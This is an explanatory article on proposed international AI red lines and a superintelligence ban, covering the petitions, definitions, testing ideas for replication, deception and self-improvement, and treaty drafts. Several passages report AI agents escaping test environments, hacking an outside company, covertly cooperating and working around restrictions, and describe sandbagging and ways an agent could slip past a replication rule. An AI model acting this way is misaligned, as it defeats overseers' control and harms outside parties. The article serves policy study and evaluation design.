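# International red lines on AI and the proposed ban on superintelligence

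## What are AI red lines, and who has called for them?

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that parties agree nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. Some red lines limit how people use AI systems, others limit how the systems behave, and a few prohibit building certain kinds of system at all. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, former heads of state and some employees of AI companies have asked governments to agree on such limits internationally. The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the public supported it.

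### Basic terms

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and what may come after them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches people across cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, far surpasses them, though campaigners and lawmakers define it differently. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. If that loop ran quickly, governments might have little time to react between generations of systems.

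Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a sufficiently capable system, the result could be a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down the system. In this debate, "uncontrollable" can mean that a system resists human control or, more strictly, that nobody can show it is controllable. Under the stricter definition, a developer who has seen no sign of trouble but has no proof of safety would already have crossed the red line.

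### Uses, behaviours and development

A red line on uses restricts what people may do with AI. One such line would forbid states from letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, however reliable the system seems. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and the think tank The Future Society, includes this example. The organisers point out that the US and Chinese heads of state already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of that decision.

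A red line on behaviours constrains how a system is designed, so it binds the developer. The usual example is a ban on systems copying themselves without permission, which applies whatever the user wants and whether or not anyone meant harm. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy blog that does not speak for the OECD, uses impersonation to show how rules on uses and behaviours differ. A rule on uses forbids a person to make a system pose as somebody else, while a rule on behaviours requires the developer to build a system that never claims to be human, even under instruction. The essay argues that developers should have to prove compliance before release, as operators of nuclear plants must, because fines and prison terms cannot deter an irreversible loss of control. It concedes that the developers of many current language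 models probably could not supply this proof, and says they "must go back to the drawing board". A behavioural line with this burden of proof might therefore keep systems of the present type off the market.

A red line on development forbids building a certain kind of system, so it applies before the system has been used or has shown any behavior. Superintelligence is the main example. Supporters want to draw the line this early because they believe nobody knows how to control such a system, so testing it after it is built might be too late.

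The OECD blog and the Global Call both divide red lines into only two kinds, uses and behaviours. The boundary between behaviours and development is blurry. For example, the Global Call's examples of behavioural lines include a ban on developing any system that people could not immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of it. Development is still worth treating as a separate category because, unlike a rule about nuclear launch, a ban on building a system requires someone to judge how far along an unfinished system is.

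Drafters of red lines have two main kinds of threshold to choose from. A compute threshold limits the calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A capability threshold limits what a model can do when people test it. Developers can estimate compute before training starts. Capability is closer to what people fear, but testers can measure it only once there is a model to test. A common unit for hardware, as opposed to a single training run, is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip.

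### Treaties, declarations and pledges

How strongly a red line binds depends on the kind of document that contains it. A binding treaty is a written agreement that creates duties for states under international law. One existing treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A political declaration creates no such duties, so a government that fails to keep its commitments breaks no law. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a declaration of this kind, a ministerial statement that committed them to identifying risk thresholds for frontier systems. At the same summit, 20 technology organisations signed a set of company pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company can generally rewrite its own pledge.

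Treaties that ban something valuable need verification, which is how parties check that others are complying. Each party will worry about breakout, when a rival moves quickly from compliance to the forbidden result. A treaty can also be a conditional prohibition, a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met. A relaxation condition is one that loosens or ends the restrictions once it is met.

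The calls described below are petitions, not treaties, declarations by states or company pledges. Their force depends on who signed them and how specific their requests were.

### The two texts of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make compliant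 systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The letter's page showed a total of 31,810 in early August 2026. The first lists deserve some caution because the text leaked before its planned release and somebody maliciously added people who had not signed, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged in its FAQ. The institute then tightened its checks. It also said that not all signers agreed with every word.

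The leading labs continued training models after the letter. It gave no way to tell whether a model still in training would be more powerful than GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked enough "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, had a more basic objection. In July 2023 it circulated a counter-letter and said the proposed halt was unrealistic and would help bad actors. Its chief executive preferred licensed professionals working to international standards (Fortune, 2023).

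The six-month limit is also odd, because the time would run out whether or not anyone had learned to make the systems safe. The letter has no test for ending the pause beyond the hope that the protocols would be ready. An earlier passage instead sets a condition with no date, that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Two and a half years later, the institute based a whole statement on a condition of this type.

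On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories agreed that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not call for a pause, a regulator or red lines.

That probably explains who signed. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all did, so the heads of three leading labs endorsed the claim that AI might end humanity. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and several professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day of release, put the total at more than 350. The center's page for the *Statement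 on AI Risk* says it was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when each person who holds it also knows that the others do, which makes it less awkward to say aloud. The statement succeeded by that standard, but it gives almost no guidance on policy, since research grants, licensing, a treaty and an outright ban would all count as ways of treating something as a priority.

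### Beijing, March 2024

A much smaller group introduced the phrase "red lines" to this series of texts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of scientists from China and the West that Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started in October 2023. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), by the research organisation FAR.AI, the hosts were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Safe AI Forum, then a FAR.AI project. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signers of the resulting statement. They included Bengio, Hinton and Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

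In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the group listed five things that AI systems must not do, from copying or improving themselves without human approval to helping people design weapons of mass destruction. These are lines on behaviours. More unusual for a petition, the signers also sketched how to enforce them:

- Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds.
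- Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met shared standards.
- Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines, by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof.
- Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The market-access idea is the most interesting of these because it gives a reluctant state a commercial reason to comply. But the signers did not say who would carry out the audit or what the thresholds would be, and they set no date. They called their list "non-exhaustive" and expected to add to it. Several of the red lines also depend on imprecise words, such as those saying that systems must not "unduly" increase their power or "substantially" help weapon designers.

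On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. This is weak evidence about Chinese policy, since praising a proposal at a meeting commits officials to little and the account comes from the hosts. The group's membership is better evidence, because it shows that well-connected experts from both countries could agree on a written list, which critics of any international agreement on AI often doubt. The dialogues have continued, and the fifth, in London in 2026, concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

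### A deadline without a list: the Global Call of September 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, with a press release headed *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, presented the call to the assembly. Its signers urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines "by the end of 2026", the first deadline set by any such call, and want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then.

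More than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations supported the campaign at launch. By late July 2026 its site listed over 90 organisations and over 300 people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, are on the list alongside computer scientists. Senior people in the AI industry also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. So did several Chinese bodies, among them the AI developer Z.ai.

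The call does not name any specific red lines. The organisers say on their site that the campaign does not endorse any, and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions together. They offer only examples, and a ban on superintelligence is not one of them. The examples of AI uses include nuclear launch, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and AI-generated sexual abuse material. The examples of AI behaviours include self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction.

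Leaving the list open was sensible because the organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree, and a fixed list would have given each of 300 eminent people something to object to. Some had reservations even about the vague version. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of the AI industry's claims, could not fully endorse the warning that AI could "soon" far surpass people. He explained in *AI red lines* that he signed anyway because too much had already gone by without a response. The open list also means that a government can welcome the idea of red lines without accepting any specific one.

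The organisers have since tried to narrow down the red lines. They held six workshops in five countries in the first six months and report that the same six areas came up independently at each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. That is encouraging, but "independently" is a strong word, since one campaign convened the workshops and its own published examples cover much the same ground.

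The organisers' timetable also falls short of the deadline in their call. The call demands red lines in operation, with enforcement, before 2027. Under the timetable, published on the same site, 2026 would end with a political declaration, either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that opens them. A binding treaty, with its list of prohibitions, verification and independent oversight body, would come later, and the organisers give no date for it.

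### One ban and two conditions: the Statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's entire operative text is a conditional prohibition. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until two conditions were met. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

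The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, like much other coverage, reported the first condition as a consensus that such systems *can* be developed safely, although the original wording is "will". Scientists could agree on "can" as soon as somebody had found a reliable method. "Will" seems to also require confidence that the people who build superintelligence, perhaps in a hurry and in competition, will use that method properly. It is unclear whether the drafters meant this stricter reading, but it is the more natural one on the words alone.

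Signers disagree about whether they asked for a ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that "experts want to ban it". Russell, who signed, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction. Both remarks appear in the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its site now dates to 2026. The disagreement is partly about tone, but it also depends on the factual question of how hard the conditions are to satisfy. If researchers could satisfy them within a few years, Russell's comparison with ordinary safety regulation is fair. If they never could, the conditional prohibition would in effect be a permanent ban.

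The operative text doesn't define superintelligence either. A context paragraph above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch release refers to "most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly". A system that narrowly beat every human at two thirds of tasks would be superintelligent under the release but not under the Statement's own page. This inconsistency is minor in a petition, but in a treaty it would determine which laboratories had to stop.

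The signers were more varied than those of the earlier calls. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, who had signed earlier calls, signed this one too. The Center for AI Safety, which had run the extinction statement, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the institute's published lists of notable signers do not include the heads of those companies. Three of those heads had signed the extinction statement in 2023, which called the risk a global priority but did not propose banning what their companies were trying to build.

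Signature counts for the Statement vary by date and source. The Nation reported over 800 at launch on 22 October 2025, and the institute announced more than 15,000 later the same day. Around the end of that month, the Statement had almost 65,000, according to the institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In late July 2026, the Statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About a week later, the institute's general page of open letters listed 134,015 for the same text. The 71,390 figure is safer to use because it comes from the dedicated site and includes a partial breakdown.

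The Global Call and the Statement share many signers, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Robinson, but they leave out nearly opposite things. The Global Call asks governments for an international agreement by a set date, but does not specify what to forbid. The Statement specifies what to forbid and when to lift the ban, but it contains no deadline and no compute or capability threshold. It also does not mention a treaty or say that the ban should be international, and it does not specify who would declare that scientists had reached consensus or whose public would have to be persuaded.

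More appeals followed in 2026. In March, a coalition that included trade unions and religious groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That deadline would fall in November 2027, almost eleven months after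 the Global Call's.

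## When would an AI system count as uncontrollable?

A ban on uncontrollable AI could put the burden of proof on either regulators or developers. Regulators might act only against systems that have visibly resisted control, for example by dodging a shutdown or getting around a restriction. They would then have to prove the fault, much as a safety agency does before ordering a car recall. Under a stricter rule, regulators might treat every sufficiently capable system as uncontrollable until its developer shows otherwise, which is roughly how medicines reach the market.

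If regulators wait for a fault before acting, they will miss dangerous systems that have not yet misbehaved or have done so only unobserved. Requiring proof of safety instead will block some systems that would have done no harm, and nobody will find out which. People who think a single failure could be irreversible would rather block harmless systems, while those who find the danger speculative see the stricter rule as a ban on anything whose safety is hard to prove, which may at present include every frontier model.

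The IDAIS statement from Beijing uses the stricter rule and puts the onus on developers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to go further. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he called for licences that require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it, and again before they release it. Before development there is no system to test, so the guarantee would have to rest on theory or on experiments with smaller models.

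Yoshua Bengio told a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026 that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, The Manila Times, 2026). On this account, a developer could in principle show that a system is safe by ruling out any one of the three. But nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably, and frontier developers do not want to give up capability, so they are left with controlling the environment through sealed test networks, monitoring and restricted access. Whether a system is controllable then depends on its surroundings as well as the model. The same model might be controllable in a sealed laboratory and uncontrollable with an internet connection and a payment card. If capabilities keep growing and alignment stays unsolved, Bengio thinks it "almost certain"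 that some systems will get through such defences, perhaps by persuading a person instead of breaking any software.

### The five Beijing lines

Of the five IDAIS red lines, those on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is "able to" do, the one on power seeking covers what it does, and the one on weapons covers how it affects other people's abilities. A perfectly obedient model that can copy itself therefore already crosses the replication line, while a model with every skill needed to seize power doesn't cross the power-seeking line until it acts. The signers may not have intended this difference, but an inspector would have to apply it.

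The red line on replication or improvement rules out any system that could copy or improve itself without human "approval and assistance". This includes building a new system that is at least as capable. Testers could check whether a model can carry out each step of copying itself. But "assistance" is vague, because it is unclear whether an engineer who supplies the computing power and then leaves the system unattended has assisted, and "improve" is even vaguer.

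**Power seeking.** Testers could place a model in a simulated company, offer it more money, permissions or computing power than its task needs, and count how often it takes them. But it is unclear what "unduly" covers. The OECD blog essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* asks whether it would include a persuasive answer, or gathering computing power for a harmless goal set by the user. The essay suggests a narrower wording, an action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but this would still cover an agent that rents a faster server because its user asked for one. The essay also suggests listing special cases, which looks more promising because inspectors can check for things like new bank accounts and administrator rights.

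**Help with weapons.** Testers usually give similar groups of people the same planning problems, let only some groups use the model, and compare the results. The word "substantially" is vague here, because whether a gain is substantial depends on who gets the help and on the baseline. Help that makes a large difference to a novice may be no use to a state weapons programme. If testers compare each new model with what people could already do using last year's models, the permitted level of help could rise every year. The IDAIS signers also forbid systems to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Those treaties bind states, so the signers presumably meant helping somebody do what the conventions prohibit.

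The cyberattack red line in the IDAIS-Beijing statement forbids systems that can, on their own, carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Testers measure this ability on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result is a poor guide to how they would fare against an alert company. But the red line concerns ability, and a government could fairly argue that both models have crossed it.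 OpenAI could reply that its public models have safeguards. The statement does not settle whether "able to" means with safeguards or without them.

**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. The other lines depend on this one, because a model that deliberately failed tests of dangerous skills would appear to comply with them all. Testers can train a model to hide a known skill and see whether a second team finds it, or check whether a model behaves differently when it has clues that it is in a test. Developers already treat this as a practical problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a frontier model released that October, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and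 nuclear risks. The word "consistently" leaves open whether fooling testers one time in ten would cross the line. A model that deceives well enough also gives the same results as an honest one, a logical difficulty that better drafting cannot remove.

### Replication, worked through

According to the OECD blog essay, replication should be one of the easier red lines to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The essay recommends first defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The example below is invented, and its wording and numbers don't come from any treaty or draft.

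> No developer may keep or deploy an AI system that can, without specific authorisation from a named person, place a working copy of itself on a computer outside the developer's control.

A "working copy" might be one that starts, accepts tasks and gets at least 90% of the original's score on a fixed set of problems. It is clearly acceptable for an engineer to order a backup, but not for a copy to run on a rented server without anyone's knowledge.

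Inspectors build a sealed imitation of the developer's network and several outside machines. They put the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where a working agent could plausibly reach them. They then run the test 300 times, each time telling the agent to copy itself out of the network and giving it the best prompts and tools they can devise. Because the wording concerns ability, they do not need to wait for the agent to try this unprompted.

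A system passes only if no run succeeds. If *n* independent runs produce no success, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 such runs put it below 1%. But if agents made 100,000 attempts a year under the same conditions, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 escapes a year. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a success, and the result would still apply only to the conditions the inspectors tried. The OECD blog essay raises this objection to statistical testing in general. Random sampling could easily miss the failures that matter most because people deliberately search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

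The result also depends on how much of the process the inspectors test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which AI agents had to find a weakness in a target, exploit it and then replicate. He reports that they succeeded about 80% of the time at finding weaknesses, 53% at exploiting them and, with ready-made helper tools, 88% at replicating. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for the whole attack. If the treaty allowed no successes, a model with these scores would fail whether inspectors tested the whole attack or only replication. With a limit of 50%, the model would pass a test of the whole attack but fail a test of replication alone.

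A typical false alarm would be a good system-administration agent. Its ordinary work includes moving large files to a new machine and starting programs there, so it would fail the test even if it had never copied itself without being asked. Drafters could avoid this by forbidding only unrequested copying, but then an obedient model that would copy itself for any criminal who asked would pass.

An agent could use a stolen key to the developer's paid online service to start new sessions of the same model, giving each one its notes and its goal. The draft would not count these sessions as copies because the weights never move, even though many more instances would be pursuing the goal without anyone's approval. The draft would also miss a case in which an agent persuades an engineer to sign off on a "backup", because a named person would have given specific authorisation. The draft could be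 amended to cover both cases, but each change would bring more ordinary activity under the ban.

### Recursive self-improvement

The IDAIS signers put copying and improvement in the same sentence, but improvement is a matter of degree rather than a single event like copying. Under the definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, improvement counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if the gains compound, so an AI that helps engineers write better software is just part of the loop.

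Campaigners concentrated on this line in 2026. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings on AI safety for diplomats and companies, issued a statement with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, two of the organisations behind the Global Call. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) they urged governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". Their complaint was that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They wanted governments to use those limits as the basis for a common threshold that independent experts would verify. They also asked for:

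- an independent authority that would require developers to demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems used only inside the company;
- auditors who decide for themselves what to test and are free to publish what they find;
- prompt public reporting of serious incidents, and an international capacity to respond that includes ways to shut systems down.

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement. It applies the stricter rule to RSI but does not define RSI or give a figure for the threshold. "Limit" is also ambiguous. In the same week, the Future of Life Institute, one of the 22 organisations, called for both a halt and a limit. Aguirre asked for a halt to the development of RSI, while the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wanted countries to press companies to limit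 its use until researchers had made it safe. These demands are very different for a company that already uses AI throughout its research.

OpenAI accepts part of the campaigners' premise. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown. OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It argues that such a system could also work on alignment, and it promises to slow or stop if the safeguards fall short.

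A red line based on the share of code that AI writes would come too late, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. It would also be the wrong measure, because code is only one input to research and, as OpenAI points out, the tasks that resist automation become the new bottlenecks.

Another option is to measure the share of research tasks that AI completes alone. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If that pace continued, the agents would pass a limit of 50% within a month or two. Success also depends on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at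 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A company could therefore move above or below a limit on the average success rate just by changing which tasks it gives its agents.

A line could instead depend on how much faster research is going overall. This comes closest to what people fear, and Google DeepMind has tried to measure it. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) added that AI wrote most of the company's production code, while about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon had scored above the trend on Google's internal capability index, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.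 That explanation may well be right, but the measure is weak because a developer can offer a cause other than RSI whenever progress speeds up, and an outsider would need the company's internal records to check.

The company's own account became harder to interpret within weeks. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 13 October that the model was available to everyone. On 29 November Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements can both be true. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls short of a compounding loop, and the lab's practice may also have changed between the two dates. But if a treaty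 used the term without defining it, a company could tell investors that it was using recursive self-improvement while denying this to inspectors.

The remaining option is to draw the line at decisions that people still make. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. A rule could require a named person to approve each experiment above a certain size and each training run for a successor model. This is close to the IDAIS wording, and companies could comply with it today.

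A rule on approvals would also be easy to satisfy without giving people much control. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the ratio was rising. Someone who approves a hundred agent-written proposals a day has little control over them. The rule would probably also need a measure of overall acceleration, to show when approvals had become a formality.

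### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. Agents at Anthropic had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and broken into companies' systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and the company's first public account to the end of July. They are committed opponents of superintelligence, and their account reflects that. But the delay matters for any rule based on observed faults, because if their dates are right, a regulator who relied on public disclosure would have learned of the problem more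 than two months late.

It is unclear whether these agents were uncontrollable even under the weaker rule. They got around restrictions and harmed an outside company. But after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, staff shut down the service on which training ran on 20 July, so people had lost control only temporarily. A law based on observed resistance would need to specify how long a loss of control must last, or how much damage it must cause, for a system to count as uncontrollable.

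Less dramatic cases raise the same question. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If working around a restriction counts as resisting control, such resistance is already fairly common, and a ban on every system that has shown it would cover leading commercial models.

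For the stricter rule, the incidents are evidence about the test environment, the part of the safety case that developers rely on most. Agents got out of supposedly secure test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This happened before or apart from any public release, so a red line that applied only when a company puts a model on sale would not have covered the incidents. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written about AI research automation with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave another reason to cover internal use. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, they said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

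Records of such incidents could also improve the red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes red lines as theoretical thresholds and incident monitoring as the source of evidence for refining and enforcing them. For example, the drafters of the invented replication rule had to guess at its false alarms and misses, but with a public record they could see which ones actually occur.

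### After a company reaches its own threshold

On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI responded by confining work on Astra to research environments with higher security, but it continued to train models. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease, and these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

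OpenAI had responded more broadly to the July breach. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and some of its other research stayed on hold for longer. So a company can stop when it chooses to. But crossing the cyber threshold led to tighter security and a reshuffling of work, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line, is now publicly available. The UK AI Security Institute believes its December result supports a "critical" rating for that model too.

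OpenAI concluded from the August figures that when new controls restrict one use of compute, researchers will find others. Therefore, if a treaty's red line applied only to one model, the developer could still use the same chips for the next one.

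## How could a treaty define superintelligence?

A red line that covers a whole class of systems would also apply to the next model trained on the same chips, but only if the drafters can define that class. Campaigners, researchers and legislators have offered three rather different definitions of superintelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence has the most demanding one: a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

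The second comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence and has drafted a full treaty against it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) informally describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their legal definition instead covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They add a presumption that anyone who develops AI above the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose.

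The third definition is in a US bill announced in September 2026. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could devise and carry out a plan to strip humanity of power, which includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

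### Would the definitions ban today's models?

Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, is superintelligent under the Statement's definition, which requires a system to beat every human at essentially everything. In October, OpenAI's own agents still could not finish most of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The models' status is less certain under the looser wording of Hardin's launch release, because there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks from which to count "most".

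A very capable system could also easily fall short of the Statement's definition. It could surpass every mathematician, programmer and hacker and still be legal because it was bad at long negotiations. But the Statement would prohibit the *development* of superintelligence, which could include work on systems that are still far from it. On that reading, a company that openly aims at superintelligence would be in breach today, even though none of its models is superintelligent.

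Under the MIRI draft, too, neither model is superintelligent. Nobody has shown that a current model could destroy humanity, and taking over an undefended practice network falls far short of that. But Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much. Training a successor to Fable 5.2 would almost certainly cross the limit, and the presumption would then establish intent. Companies could probably keep offering their existing models, because the draft is meant to preserve access to current, safe applications.

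The bill might ban both models outright. A prosecutor could argue that they match human professionals in mathematics, software and computer security, and that this is already a broad range. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist, which is a much higher standard. The best defence is that Sanders and Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. If today's frontier models were already superintelligent, the pause would cover little else, so a court might well infer that the sponsors meant more capable systems.

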